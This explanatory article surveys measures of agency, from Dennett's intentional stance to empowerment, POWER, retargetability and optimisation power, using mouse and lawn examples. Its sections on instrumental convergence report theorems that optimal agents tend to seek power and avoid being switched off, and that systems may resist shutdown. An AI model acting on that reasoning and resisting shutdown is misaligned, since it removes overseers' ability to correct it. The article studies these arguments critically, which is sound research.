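# Effective goal-directed action as a measure of agency

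## What it means to act effectively towards a goal

Agency is the capacity to act, and an agent is anything that has this capacity. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about what counts as an agent. One approach is to treat agency as a matter of degree, define an agent as a system whose behaviour is directed at a goal, and try to measure how strongly it is directed. Effective goal-directed action is action that a system chooses because of a goal and that makes reaching the goal more likely than under a stated alternative, called the baseline. A thermostat that switches on the boiler in a cold room does this to a very small degree, and a firm that cuts its prices to win customers does it to a larger degree.

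### The standard conception and its limits

Philosophers usually equate agency with the capacity for intentional action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls this the standard conception and traces it to work by Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s. It is narrower than the widest sense of the word, which includes acid acting on metal and the moon acting on the tides. If a woman turns on a light and unintentionally alerts a burglar, alerting the burglar is something she does only because the same event was intentional under another description, "turning on the light".

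On this conception, acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. In Davidson's early version, a reason is a desire paired with a belief. For example, a person who flips a light switch wants to see and believes that flipping the switch will let her. The standard theory adds that an event is an intentional action when such mental states cause it in the right way.

Philosophers have struggled to explain what it means for an intention to cause an outcome "in the right way". In a case from Roderick Chisholm, a nephew sets out to kill his uncle for the inheritance. On the drive to his uncle's house, he accidentally runs over and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew's intention caused the drive, and the drive caused the death he wanted, but only by coincidence.

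The conception fits adult humans well enough but fits other things badly, because most of its defenders take desires and beliefs to be mental representations, or inner states with content. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have such states, which would exclude dogs. Other philosophers are more willing to attribute them to animals, but it remains doubtful whether a bacterium, a committee or a chess program has any inner state that would count as a belief.

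In 2009, Barandiaran and colleagues proposed a less demanding standard, minimal agency, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. A minimal agent is a unified entity, distinguishable from its surroundings, that does something by itself in accord with a goal or norm. Bacteria qualify, with their own continued existence as the goal. But the entity must also maintain itself through its metabolism, which excludes machines. Comparing a mouse, a company and a program on one scale requires a test that does not depend on what they are made of.

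### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett (1981) offered such a test in *True Believers*. He distinguished three strategies for predicting what a system will do. The first, the physical stance, is to work out what the system is made of and apply the laws of physics. The second, the design stance, is to ignore what the system is made of and assume it will do what it is designed to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or chips, though the prediction fails if someone fills the clock with liquid helium.

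To take Dennett's intentional stance, one treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act to further those wants in light of those beliefs. Dennett holds that any system for which this strategy yields many reliable predictions is a believer in the full sense. He applies the strategy to people, mammals (trappers rely on it), clams, a chess computer and, with some irony, the thermostat.

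In his best illustration, a woman answers the phone in her kitchen, learns that the caller will be home within the hour with his boss, and asks him to buy a bottle of wine on the way. A listener can now predict that within the hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. A being who made the same prediction from physics alone would have to follow every turn and every touch of the brakes. The listener can skip those details because the caller will find some route home. Goals are useful for prediction in large part because such predictions don't depend on the route taken.

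Dennett raises the obvious objection that his strategy would work on anything, even the lectern in his lecture room. The lectern behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. He answers that attributing these beliefs and desires to the lectern gives us no predictive power that we did not already have. We knew that the lectern would stay put, and we made up the beliefs and desires to fit.

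A goal has to improve on the predictions available without it, so a score needs a baseline. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares how well a goal predicts behaviour with how well pure chance predicts it.

Dennett holds that predictive success settles whether a system has goals. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) suggests more cautiously that predictive success is evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence of the ability to drive. Doubts about whether goals are objective at all apply to both views, but one can measure predictive success without resolving those doubts.

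Being able to predict an agent's actions from its goal does not show that those actions are effective. A prisoner's pounding on a locked door is easy to predict from her wish to get out, but it does not get her out.

### Three conditions

A fuller account must include how the system can affect the world. In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, which studies agency with causal models, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues list several dimensions along which agency can vary by degree. Three of these provide the conditions for effective goal-directed action. Their example is Mr Jones, who has a lawn and a sprinkler.

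First, the system must have options. Mr Jones can turn the sprinkler on or leave it off. He meets this condition even if his decision has causes and someone could foresee it. List similarly argues that a computer program can be deterministic at the level of its circuits and still have more than one course open to it at the level at which we describe its choices. He adds that every explanation by goals assumes options. For example, a political scientist who explains a vote by the voter's preferences assumes that the voter could have picked another party.

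Second, the choice between options affects the outcome. The probability of a green lawn depends on what Mr Jones does with the sprinkler.

The third and most important condition is that the choice among the options depends on what they bring about. Mr Jones waters the lawn because watering makes it green, and if he had a kind of grass that needed no water, he would probably leave the sprinkler off. Checking this condition requires asking what he would do if the consequences were different, so a record of what he actually did may not be enough. List's own third condition, causal control, is similar. It requires that the agent would not have acted without the intention, and would have acted again with the same intention in similar circumstances.

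Each condition can fail while something that looks like agency remains:

- A falling boulder can flatten a house. It has large effects and no options, so there is no choice for the other two conditions to apply to.
- A completely paralysed planner can weigh one plan against another and settle on the best, for good reasons. Nothing outside her head depends on which plan she settles on. (If only bodily movements count as options, she has none, and MacDermott and colleagues class her that way in their post. If her decisions count, she has plenty of options and the second condition is the one that fails.)
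- A lucky gambler stands before two slot machines. The red one pays out on half of all pulls and the blue one on a tenth, and both display their odds. She plays the red machine because she likes red, and wins. She had options, and they differed in their consequences, but if somebody had swapped the odds she would have walked to the red machine all the same.

If the gambler had played roulette, the choice of number would not have affected the chance of winning, because every number on a fair wheel is equally likely. The second and third conditions would both have failed.

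This measure of agency depends on which options and outcomes someone has listed. As the working group's post notes, if the sprinkler breaks, Mr Jones has no agency over the lawn, though he can still walk around the garden.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Even when all the conditions hold, the question "how much of an agent is it?" can mean several things. The lawn example, with invented numbers, shows how these meanings differ. In a dry summer, the lawn has a 95% chance of staying green if someone waters it and a 10% chance if nobody does. In a wet summer, the chances are 95% and 90%.

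Mr Jones *could change* the probability of a green lawn by the gap between those figures, which is 85 percentage points in the dry summer and 5 in the wet one. This is his influence, and it is the same whether or not he cares about grass. He *aims at* a green lawn, preferably without wasted water. What he *achieves* is whatever happens to the lawn. If he waters in the dry summer and leaves the sprinkler off in the wet one, his lawn is green with probability 95% in the first and 90% in the second, so he achieves nearly the same in both. But in the wet summer the rain kept the lawn green, and the lawn would have done just as well without him.

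The remaining quantity is how far the achievement *is due to Mr Jones's aiming*, which differs from the effect of his action. Suppose a neighbour has an identical lawn and runs his sprinkler every day because he likes the hiss. In the dry summer his watering raises the chance of a green lawn by 85 percentage points, as Mr Jones's does, but none of that rise is due to aiming at a green lawn. The difference would show in the wet summer, when Mr Jones turns his sprinkler off and the neighbour leaves his on.

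Chisholm's nephew is a harder case. He meets all three conditions because he had options, his setting out made his uncle's death more likely, and he set out because he expected that result. But the death did not happen the way he planned. An average over many such drives would hide this, so a raised probability can show that aiming at a goal works in general without showing that it worked in a particular case.

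### Probability, utility and bits

The measures share some basic mathematics. A *probability distribution* lists the possible outcomes with their probabilities, which add up to 1. For example, the watered lawn is green with probability 0.95 and brown with probability 0.05. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Mr Jones's policy is to water with probability 1 in a dry summer and 0 in a wet one, and the neighbour's is to water with probability 1 in both.

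A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes so that the preferred action is the one with the higher *expected utility*, the average of those numbers weighted by probability. Suppose a green lawn has utility 1 for Mr Jones, a brown one has utility 0, and watering subtracts 0.2. In the dry summer, watering has an expected utility of 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75 and leaving the sprinkler off has 0.10, so he waters. In the wet summer, watering still has 0.75 but leaving the sprinkler off has 0.90, so he leaves it off.

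Utilities have no natural unit. Doubling every utility and adding 3 changes the dry-summer comparison to 4.5 against 3.2 and the wet-summer one to 4.5 against 4.8. Mr Jones behaves as before, but his gain from watering in the dry summer goes from 0.65 to 1.3. Saying that an action "gained 1.3 units of utility" therefore means little until someone fixes the scale.

A *baseline* is what we assume would happen without the system, or if it acted at random or by default. Suppose the baseline for the dry summer is a sprinkler that stays off. The lawn is then green with probability 10%, and Mr Jones's policy, which raises this to 95%, adds 85 percentage points. If the baseline is instead a coin toss between watering and not watering, the probability is 52.5%, halfway between 10% and 95%, and the same policy adds only 42.5 points. Both figures are correct, but they can be interpreted only if the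 baseline is stated.

Several measures use *bits*, the unit of information. An event of probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so an event of probability 1/2 carries one bit and an event of probability 1/8 carries three. The logarithm is convenient because the probabilities of independent events multiply while their bits add. If these two events are independent, the probability that both occur is 1/16, and together they carry four bits.

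Bits can also express how much knowing an agent's goal helps to predict its actions. Dennett remarks that a chess player usually has many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are sensible. If there are 24 legal moves and the player always picks one of the six sensible ones, knowing that she wants to win raises the chance of guessing her move from 1/24 to 1/6, a factor of four, or two bits. Some authors use natural logarithms instead and measure in nats, where one bit is about 0.69 nats.

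### Two mice

A simpler example than the lawn allows a direct comparison of the measures. In the mouse paper, MacDermott and colleagues place a mouse at the centre of a small grid, with a piece of cheese to the left or right with equal probability. The mouse observes which side the cheese is on, then moves left or right. Its utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not (1 and 0 would lead to the same preferences). One version of the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8.

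That mouse, here called Mouse A, chooses the right direction 80% of the time and always moves in the direction it chose. Mouse B, which is not in the paper, always chooses the right direction, but its floor is slippery and 20% of its moves go the opposite way.

| | Chooses the right direction | Moves as it chose | Gets the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse A | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Mouse B | 100% | 80% | 80% |
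| Random mouse | 50% | either floor | 50% |

The random mouse chooses by tossing a coin, and its chance of getting the cheese is the same on either floor. On the slippery floor, it gets the cheese if it chooses correctly and does not slip, or if it chooses wrongly and slips, so its chance is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

Both A and B meet the three conditions. Each can go left or right, its choice changes its chance of getting the cheese, and its choices shift if somebody moves the cheese to the other side. But A fails because it chooses the wrong direction, while B fails because it slips on the floor. Records of only where the cheese was and where the mouse ended up give the same statistics for both mice, so any measure based on those records alone must give them the same score. A measure that separates them must also distinguish the direction each mouse chose from the effect of slipping.

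## How much a system's choices can change the future

Mr Jones's influence over his lawn was easy to express as the difference between two probabilities, because he had two options and the lawn could only end up green or brown. Most systems have more options and more possible outcomes, and two general measures cover these cases. *Empowerment*, from information theory, measures roughly how many different futures a system can reliably bring about. *POWER*, capitalized to distinguish it from the everyday word, is the average value a system could obtain across many possible goals.

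### Actions as messages

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005, borrowing from the theory of communication. In that theory, a sender picks a message and sends it through a noisy channel, such as a bad telephone line, and a receiver tries to infer the message from what arrives. In empowerment, the system's action is the message, the world is the channel, and the state of the world some time later is what arrives. The more reliably an onlooker could infer the action from the later state, the more the action influenced that state.

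Putting a number on this requires *entropy*, written H, which is the average number of bits that a variable carries. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a coin with two heads has none. Call the action A and the later state S′. The *mutual information* between them is the entropy of the later state minus the entropy that remains once one knows the action:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

It is high when the actions lead to many different results and each action has a predictable result.

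Mutual information also depends on how often the system takes each action. A person who never touches a light switch conveys nothing with it, though she could. Empowerment is about what the system could do, so it takes the maximum over all the ways of dividing probability among the actions:

Empowerment = max over p(a) of Σ p(a) p(s′ | a) log₂ [ p(s′ | a) / p(s′) ]

The sum runs over every action a and every later state s′, where p(s′ | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s′, and p(s′) is the overall probability of s′ when the system picks its actions according to p(a). Information theorists call this maximum the *channel capacity*. In a world without chance, it is the logarithm of the number of states the system can reach, so a system that can reach eight states has a capacity of 3 bits. If every action leads to the same state, the capacity is zero.

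Whoever applies the formula has to decide how far ahead to look and which parts of the later state to include. An "action" can be a sequence of moves, and the later state can be limited to what one sensor detects.

### Finding the maximum

Researchers usually find the best p(a) with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm of 1972. It starts from any mix that includes all the actions, such as one with equal probabilities. For each action, it computes how much the action's results differ, in bits, from those of the whole mix. It then multiplies the action's probability by 2 to the power of that number, rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, and repeats.

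Suppose a mouse can step left, step right, or jump and land on either side with equal probability. If it chooses each action a third of the time, it ends up on each side half the time. A step left or right carries 1 bit because it makes certain what was otherwise an even chance, and a jump carries none, so the average is 0.67 bits. One round of the algorithm changes the probabilities from a third each to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which raises the average to 0.8 bits, and another round raises it to 0.89. The average approaches 1 bit as the probability of jumping approaches zero.

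The computation grows quickly with the horizon. A mouse with three actions has 59,049 different sequences of ten moves. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) described the algorithm as needing too much computation for a robot to run while it operates, and proposed a faster approximation. Machines that move continuously also need an approximation, because they have infinitely many actions. The approximation in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) treats the actions as small nudges and keeps only the part of the world's response that is proportional to them. It adds sensor noise, without which the capacity would be infinite, and divides a fixed amount of effort among the directions in which nudges show up most clearly.

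### What the mice could do

How much a system's choices can change the future also depends on the situation. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) distinguishes general empowerment, which averages the world's responses over all situations, from context-dependent empowerment, which takes one situation at a time. Suppose the only outcome that counts is whether the mouse gets the cheese. If the cheese is on the left, stepping left gets it and stepping right does not, so a mouse on a firm floor has 1 bit of empowerment. If we first average over both positions of the cheese, each step gets it half the time, and the same mouse has zero empowerment. The example therefore assumes that the cheese is on the left and that the mouse and the onlooker both know it.

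Mouse A always moves as it chose. It can end up on either side at will, so it has 1 bit. Mouse B slips to the opposite side 20% of the time. If it used both directions equally often, its final position would still have an entropy of 1 bit, but an onlooker who knew its choice would remain unsure where it ended up. That remaining uncertainty is

H(0.2) = 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) + 0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) = 0.72 bits

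and Mouse B's empowerment is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. This looks low for a mouse that goes where it wants four times out of five. But a mouse without any control would go where it wants half the time, so the relevant range starts at 50%. The figure also has a practical meaning. If Mouse B used its moves as a code, with enough repetition to correct for the slips, it could send at most about 28 bits per hundred moves without errors.

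Empowerment therefore separates two mice that get the cheese equally often, by ignoring Mouse A's poor choices. Mouse A picks the wrong direction a fifth of the time, but this doesn't affect its score because the formula replaces the mouse's actual choices with the best possible mix. As *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) stresses, empowerment concerns a system's potential actions, and the mix that achieves the capacity generally differs from how the system behaves. Influence alone does not show agency, since a mouse that tosses a coin to choose its direction on the firm floor has 1 bit, the same as Mouse A, and so does a mouse that dislikes cheese and runs from it.

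Using the mouse's actual choices instead of the maximum makes the problem worse. When the cheese is on the left, Mouse A goes left 80% of the time, so its choices carry 0.72 bits into its final position. The coin-tossing mouse's choices carry a full bit, and those of a perfect mouse, which always goes left, carry none. Reaching the maximum requires randomness, which good pursuit of a goal usually removes. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves more generally that once the goal is known, a pursuer who never acts at random generates no information of this kind, however successful she is.

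### Influence that serves no goal

Empowerment does set an upper limit on how reliably someone can achieve different goals. Suppose a person might hold any one of four mutually exclusive goals and can achieve whichever she holds. Her actions can then select any of four results, so her empowerment must be at least log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With less, she cannot reliably achieve all four goals, though one of them may come true without her. The requirement is lower if she succeeds less often, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate by how much.

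A person can have high empowerment without being able to reach any of her goals. In one of their examples, a robot controls what a person's buttons do. Under one setting, the buttons flip switches on a board of seven, which has no connection to any of the four goals she might have. At each step she can flip one switch or leave the board alone, so she has eight options, and over three steps there are 8³ = 512 possible courses of events, or 9 bits. Under the other setting, the buttons do not affect the board but let her reach any one of the four goals. She can do so at any of the three steps or do nothing, which makes 13 possible courses of events, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised her empowerment would therefore choose the first setting, under which she cannot reach any of the goals.

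The score also doesn't fall when choices lead to the wrong results. If the floor always sends the mouse the opposite way, the mouse's final position still reveals its choice perfectly, so the score is 1 bit, but the mouse will miss the cheese every time until it learns about the reversal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an interface that, with probability 0.9, delivers whichever of two goals the user pursues. When they swap the two results, an onlooker can still learn 0.9 bits about what the user was trying to do, but the user's success rate falls from 90% to zero.

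These cases are constructed, and ordinary ones may be less extreme. The same researchers generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. Every outcome was a possible goal, so no influence was irrelevant. Even then, only 57.8% of the environments had one state that ranked highest both in empowerment and in how much a goal-seeker's results revealed about her goal.

### Mistaking a schedule for a choice

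Measuring empowerment requires deciding what counts as the system's action. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, builds his account of agency around the errors that this decision allows. (The "six birds" are six processes by which, in his theory, stable large-scale things emerge from small-scale ones.) He distinguishes *agenthood* (whether there is a lasting unit with something that counts as an action) from *agency* (whether that unit's actions change what happens outside it). He measures agency by empowerment, restricted to action sequences that the unit has the resources to carry out.

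His test world is a small ring on which a simulated unit moves left or right. The unit can suffer damage, and it has a budget for moving and for repairs. To measure persistence, he counts the states from which the unit can always keep itself safe, whatever random events occur. In what he calls the full version, which does not include learning, there are 64 such states, and the median empowerment over two moves is 1.66 bits. When he removes the unit's ability to repair itself, the number of safe states drops to zero. When he instead removes a rule that made the effect of a move depend on its timing, the number of safe states stays at 64, but empowerment falls to 1.12 bits. The unit's influence can therefore be lowered without reducing its persistence. The fall appears only for sequences of two or more moves, since order cannot matter to a single move, so a one-step measurement would have missed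 it.

Tsiokos also runs two checks against false positives. In one, a system with only one available action has 0 bits at every horizon, even if it moves a lot, so the measure does not count motion alone as agency. This result follows directly from the formula, since a single possible message conveys no information.

In the other check, an outside schedule fixes what happens next in a toy system, and the agent's actions have no effect. An analyst who correctly treats the schedule as part of the surroundings gets 0 bits, but one who treats it as the agent's action gets 1 bit. In the mouse example, suppose a machine tilts the box left on some days and right on others, and the mouse slides to the lower end. A researcher who logs "went left" and "went right" as the mouse's choices will find that they match its final position perfectly, and nothing in the log will reveal the mistake. To discover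 it, he would have to make the mouse try to go the other way and see that it still slides to the lower end.

The simulations are small and come from a single author, and not all of his measures give such clear results. He also scores the instability over time of a coarse description of the unit that omits the damage. In an experiment dedicated to this score, repairs cut it from 1 to 0. But in his comparison of variants, the full system with repairs scores 0.33 and the version without repairs scores 0, so the score does not depend on repairs in any simple way. His distinction between lasting and having influence doesn't rely on this score. He also doesn't offer empowerment as an account of goals, noting that an agent with a lot of it can be aimless and that a strongly goal-directed one may have little.

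### POWER

Empowerment treats all differences between outcomes alike. An alternative is to measure how much the available actions would be worth to someone with a goal, averaged over the goals she might have. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines POWER this way, following the view of some philosophers that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals.

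Their setting is a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of decisions over time. It has a finite number of states, and in each of them the agent picks an action that determines the probabilities of the next state. A *reward function* R gives a number to every state, and the agent collects that number whenever it is there. Rewards that come later count for less: each step of delay multiplies them by a *discount rate* γ between 0 and 1. The *optimal value* V\*(s) is the total discounted reward that the best possible policy would collect from state s onwards. POWER is then

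POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V\*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

where E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent is already in s and has no say over the reward there. The factor in front turns a total over all future time back into a reward per step. For example, suppose an agent is stuck for good in a state with reward 0.6, and γ is 0.9. Its optimal value is 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. Subtracting 0.6 leaves 5.4, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.6 again.

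Suppose an agent reaches a fork in a road. The left branch leads to one final outcome. The right branch leads to a junction from which the agent can go to any of three final outcomes. Once it reaches a final outcome, it stays there. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The reward at the end of the left branch is 1/2 on average, so the agent's POWER there is 1/2. At the junction, the agent can pick the best of three rewards. The best of k independent draws is k/(k + 1) on average, so its POWER there is 3/4.

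Now ask how often the right branch is the better one, for an agent patient enough to care only about where it ends up. Each of the four final outcomes is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them lie on the right. So 3/4 of reward functions favour the right branch. (The two figures of 3/4 agree because the draws are uniform. With another distribution the average reward would change, but as long as the draws were independent and ties had no chance of occurring, the share of reward functions would still be 3/4.)

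Suppose the two final positions in the mouse example have random rewards of the same kind. On a firm floor, a mouse that picks the better side gets 2/3 on average. On the slippery floor, it reaches the better side 80% of the time and otherwise ends up on the worse one, which is worth 1/3 on average, so its average reward is 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6.

| Floor | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
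| Firm (Mouse A) | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| Slips 20% of the time (Mouse B) | 0.28 bits | 0.60 |
| Slips 50% of the time | 0 bits | 0.50 |

Going from no control to full control raises POWER by 0.17. Mouse B has 60% of that gain but only 28% of the bits that a mouse with full control has. Both measures rank the mice in the same order, but slips reduce the bits by a larger share than they reduce the gain in POWER. Both measures describe the floor more than the mouse, so a mouse that chooses its moves by tossing a coin scores the same as any other mouse on the same floor.

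Turner and colleagues think that POWER handles time better than empowerment. In one of their small environments, a state's empowerment alternates depending on whether one looks an even or an odd number of steps ahead, so it never settles on a long-run value. In two other environments, the agent can reach equally many states at every horizon, but only in one can it choose its intermediate stop independently of its final one. Empowerment is the same in both, while POWER is usually higher in the one with the free choice. Turner and colleagues grant that one could adjust empowerment to account for the whole path, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use such a version.

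A weakness of POWER is that it assumes the agent follows the best possible policy. One possible policy for any person is to buy next week's winning lottery ticket, but we would not normally say that she has the power to win. To deal with this, Turner and colleagues also define a version that uses the policy the agent would actually follow for each reward function. In their example, the agent can reach five final outcomes, but two of them each require one specific action out of an astronomical number. If the reward for each outcome is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that knows how to reach all five scores 5/6, the average value of the highest of the five rewards. An agent that has not found the two specific actions scores 3/4, and one that acts at random scores 1/2.

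This version does distinguish a mouse with a goal from one without. If Mouse A and Mouse B would pursue any goal as well as they pursue cheese, each gets the better side 80% of the time and scores 0.6, while the coin-tosser scores 0.5. But using this version requires knowing what each mouse would do if it wanted something else.

### Why most goals favour open options

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *instrumental convergence* thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying alive and acquiring resources. Turner and colleagues set out to prove a version of this by swapping rewards.

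Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate it with the video game Pac-Man. The player can go left and die at once, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose that some agent values these three outcomes at 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
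| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

In either of the orders under which death is best, swapping death's value with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple best. These four swaps produce four different orders, so for every order that favours death there are two that favour survival. The argument does not depend on the particular numbers, and would work as well with 7, 6 and −100. Nor does it depend on rewards being uniform or independent.

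The general theorems require one side to offer a copy of the other side's options, and possibly more, rather than simply more outcomes. If everything the agent could do after going left has a counterpart after going right, then any reward function that favours left can be rearranged into one that favours right. Under some further conditions on the layout, going right is then optimal for at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function on which the two sides differ, and it leads to at least as much POWER for at least half of those on which POWER differs. Turner and colleagues also prove an easier result to apply, that agents maximising their long-run average reward tend not to end up in any particular final state if they can reach others. Being switched off is usually a final state in these models, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions. The same reasoning suggests that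 a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase straight away, because a broken vase leaves it with fewer options.

The theorems assume that the world has finitely many states, that the agent sees its state in full and acts optimally, and that rewards belong to states. The options on one side must match those on the other exactly, and irregular randomness in the environment can easily break this match. The result also depends on how much the agent values later rewards. At the fork in the road, an agent that cares only about the next reward compares the reward of the left outcome with that of the junction. Either is equally likely to be higher, so the preference for the right branch disappears. "Most" means most rearrangements, with each counted once.

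The definition of POWER doesn't guarantee that optimal agents seek it. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one route leads to a state with access to three lasting outcomes, and another leads to a state with access to only two of them. When rewards are uniformly distributed, the first state has a POWER of 3/4 and the second has 2/3. But the route with more POWER is optimal for only a third of reward functions. For the other two thirds, the best outcome is one of the two that the other route reaches more directly.

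### Objections

The theorems count goals, but they don't establish which goals real systems will have. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that some rearrangements of rewards across outcomes are likelier than others in practice. They add that their results don't prove that superintelligent systems would seek power. A trained system also may not pursue its reward function at all. Turner and Tadepalli point out that reward adjusts a network during training, which does not ensure that the network will aim at reward in new situations.

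Other critics accept random goals for the sake of argument and ask what follows. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to study an agent with random desires. He found that it would still be biased towards certain choices, including those that preserve its desires and those that leave less to chance.

A small example shows how a bias against chance can arise. An agent can have one outcome for certain, toss a coin between two others, or toss a coin between another two. If the outcomes' rewards are independent and uniformly distributed, the certain outcome is best for 38% of reward functions and each gamble is best for 31%. The gambles are best less often because each is worth the average of its two outcomes, and averages are less often extreme.

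This matters because plans for gaining power often depend on events that the agent cannot foresee. Gallow describes two opposing effects. An early choice that opens up more later choices belongs to more plans, so the best plan is more likely to include it. But such plans also leave more to chance, which counts against them. He says that he has no idea which effect would be stronger in a given decision. The fork in the road shows that extra outcomes make a branch more attractive only so far as the agent can steer towards the one it wants. If the agent can choose freely at the junction, the right branch is better under 3/4 of reward functions. If the wind decides among the three outcomes, the right branch is worth their average, and it is better under only half of reward functions.

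*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the thesis contains some truth but probably doesn't predict much, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals. One option may offer more money and another more free time, and neither contains a copy of the other. POWER assigns a number to each, but that number depends on the chosen distribution of goals. Turner and colleagues note that if the only goal considered is being in a certain dead end, that dead end has the most POWER. The 2025 paper finds the thesis more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This is plausible because an agent that could bring about almost anything has little need to choose between kinds of power.

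### Retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli had already dropped the assumption of optimal behaviour in 2022. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function or just a number, and produces a decision. A procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if some fixed rearrangement of the setting turns every case where the procedure favours the first set into a case where it favours the other. If there are n such rearrangements and they never lead to the same setting twice, then among the rearrangements of any setting, at least n times as many make the procedure favour the other set as make it favour the first. In the Pac-Man example n is 2, and at the fork in the road it is 3.

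The theorem does not require a rational agent. For example, a die roll could decide whether Pac-Man dies, so that he dies on a 1 and survives on any other number. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers changes the decision, so this procedure is retargetable. An agent that always picked the outcome it valued least would also avoid death under most settings. The theorem does not apply to a procedure that kills Pac-Man whatever the setting, because that procedure is not retargetable.

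Turner and Tadepalli's longer example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player starts in a room with a key and can find a sword elsewhere. Suppose a learning algorithm gets a fixed reward for each kind of item it holds at the end. If it can explore well enough to find the sword but still learns to stay in the first room, the reward for the key must be larger. Swapping the two rewards would then make it learn to leave the room. DQN, a well-known algorithm from 2015, never got out of the first room under any such reward, so changing these rewards could not retarget it. They speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, because a training method is more useful if it can be aimed at many different tasks. If so, the tendency towards power would grow with ability.

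This answers the complaint about optimal agents. It also weakens the complaint about systems that don't pursue their reward, because the theorem applies as long as changing the reward changes what the trained system does. But the theorem still counts settings, and developers don't choose those at random either. They test systems and discard the ones they dislike, which could lead them to one of the rare settings under which a system does not resist being switched off. Turner and colleagues suspect that such settings may be hard to specify, but the counting argument cannot show how hard.

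## Measuring achievement against what would have happened anyway

Empowerment gives a coin-tossing mouse the same score as Mouse A. To tell whether a mouse uses its options well, we need to know which outcome it wanted and how often it got it. We also need to allow for luck, since the coin-tosser gets the cheese half the time without trying. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, proposed a score that accounts for both goals and luck in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008).

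### Optimisation power

The score requires a ranking of the possible outcomes from best to worst, and a baseline that gives each of them a probability. Take the outcome that occurred, add up the baseline probabilities of all outcomes at least as good (including that one), and take the negative base-2 logarithm of the total:

OP(x) = −log₂ Σ p(y), summing over every outcome y at least as good as x

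The total is the chance of doing at least this well under the baseline, and each extra bit means that this chance is half as large. Yudkowsky calls the number of bits *optimisation power*. His simplest version counts outcomes, which treats them all as equally likely under the baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which MacDermott co-wrote, uses baseline probabilities instead, as the formula above does. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable when the chance is tiny. For example, someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as one of Shakespeare's.

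Suppose eight outcomes are equally likely under the baseline and a system achieves the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the chance of doing at least as well under the baseline is 1/4, and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits, and the worst would score 0 because every outcome is at least as good as it.

The outcomes need not be equally likely. In an example from the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, somebody builds a robot that tidies a room. The room would have been tidy with probability 1/2048 without the robot, so the robot scores 11 bits, since 2048 is 2¹¹. If a flatmate would have tidied the room half the time anyway, the robot would score 1 bit.

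An action can have several possible results, so its score is an average, weighted by how likely the action makes each one:

OP(a) = Σ p(x | a) OP(x)

A robot that tidies the room on 90% of days and leaves it untidy on the rest scores 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.9 bits.

If the baseline is a mouse that chooses by tossing a coin, getting the cheese is worth 1 bit and missing it is worth 0 bits. Mouse A and Mouse B each succeed 80% of the time, so both score 0.8 bits on average. This measure cannot distinguish the two mice, and neither can any other measure based only on where they end up.

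The coin-tossing mouse scores 0.5 bits even though it is the baseline, because a score of zero means that the worst outcome occurred, and random behaviour usually does better than that. The average score for random behaviour depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. With eight equally likely outcomes it is 1.09 bits, and it approaches 1.44 as the number of outcomes grows. A score of 1 bit is therefore excellent in the mouse's box but worse than chance in the example with eight outcomes. Anyone reporting such a score should also report the baseline's score.

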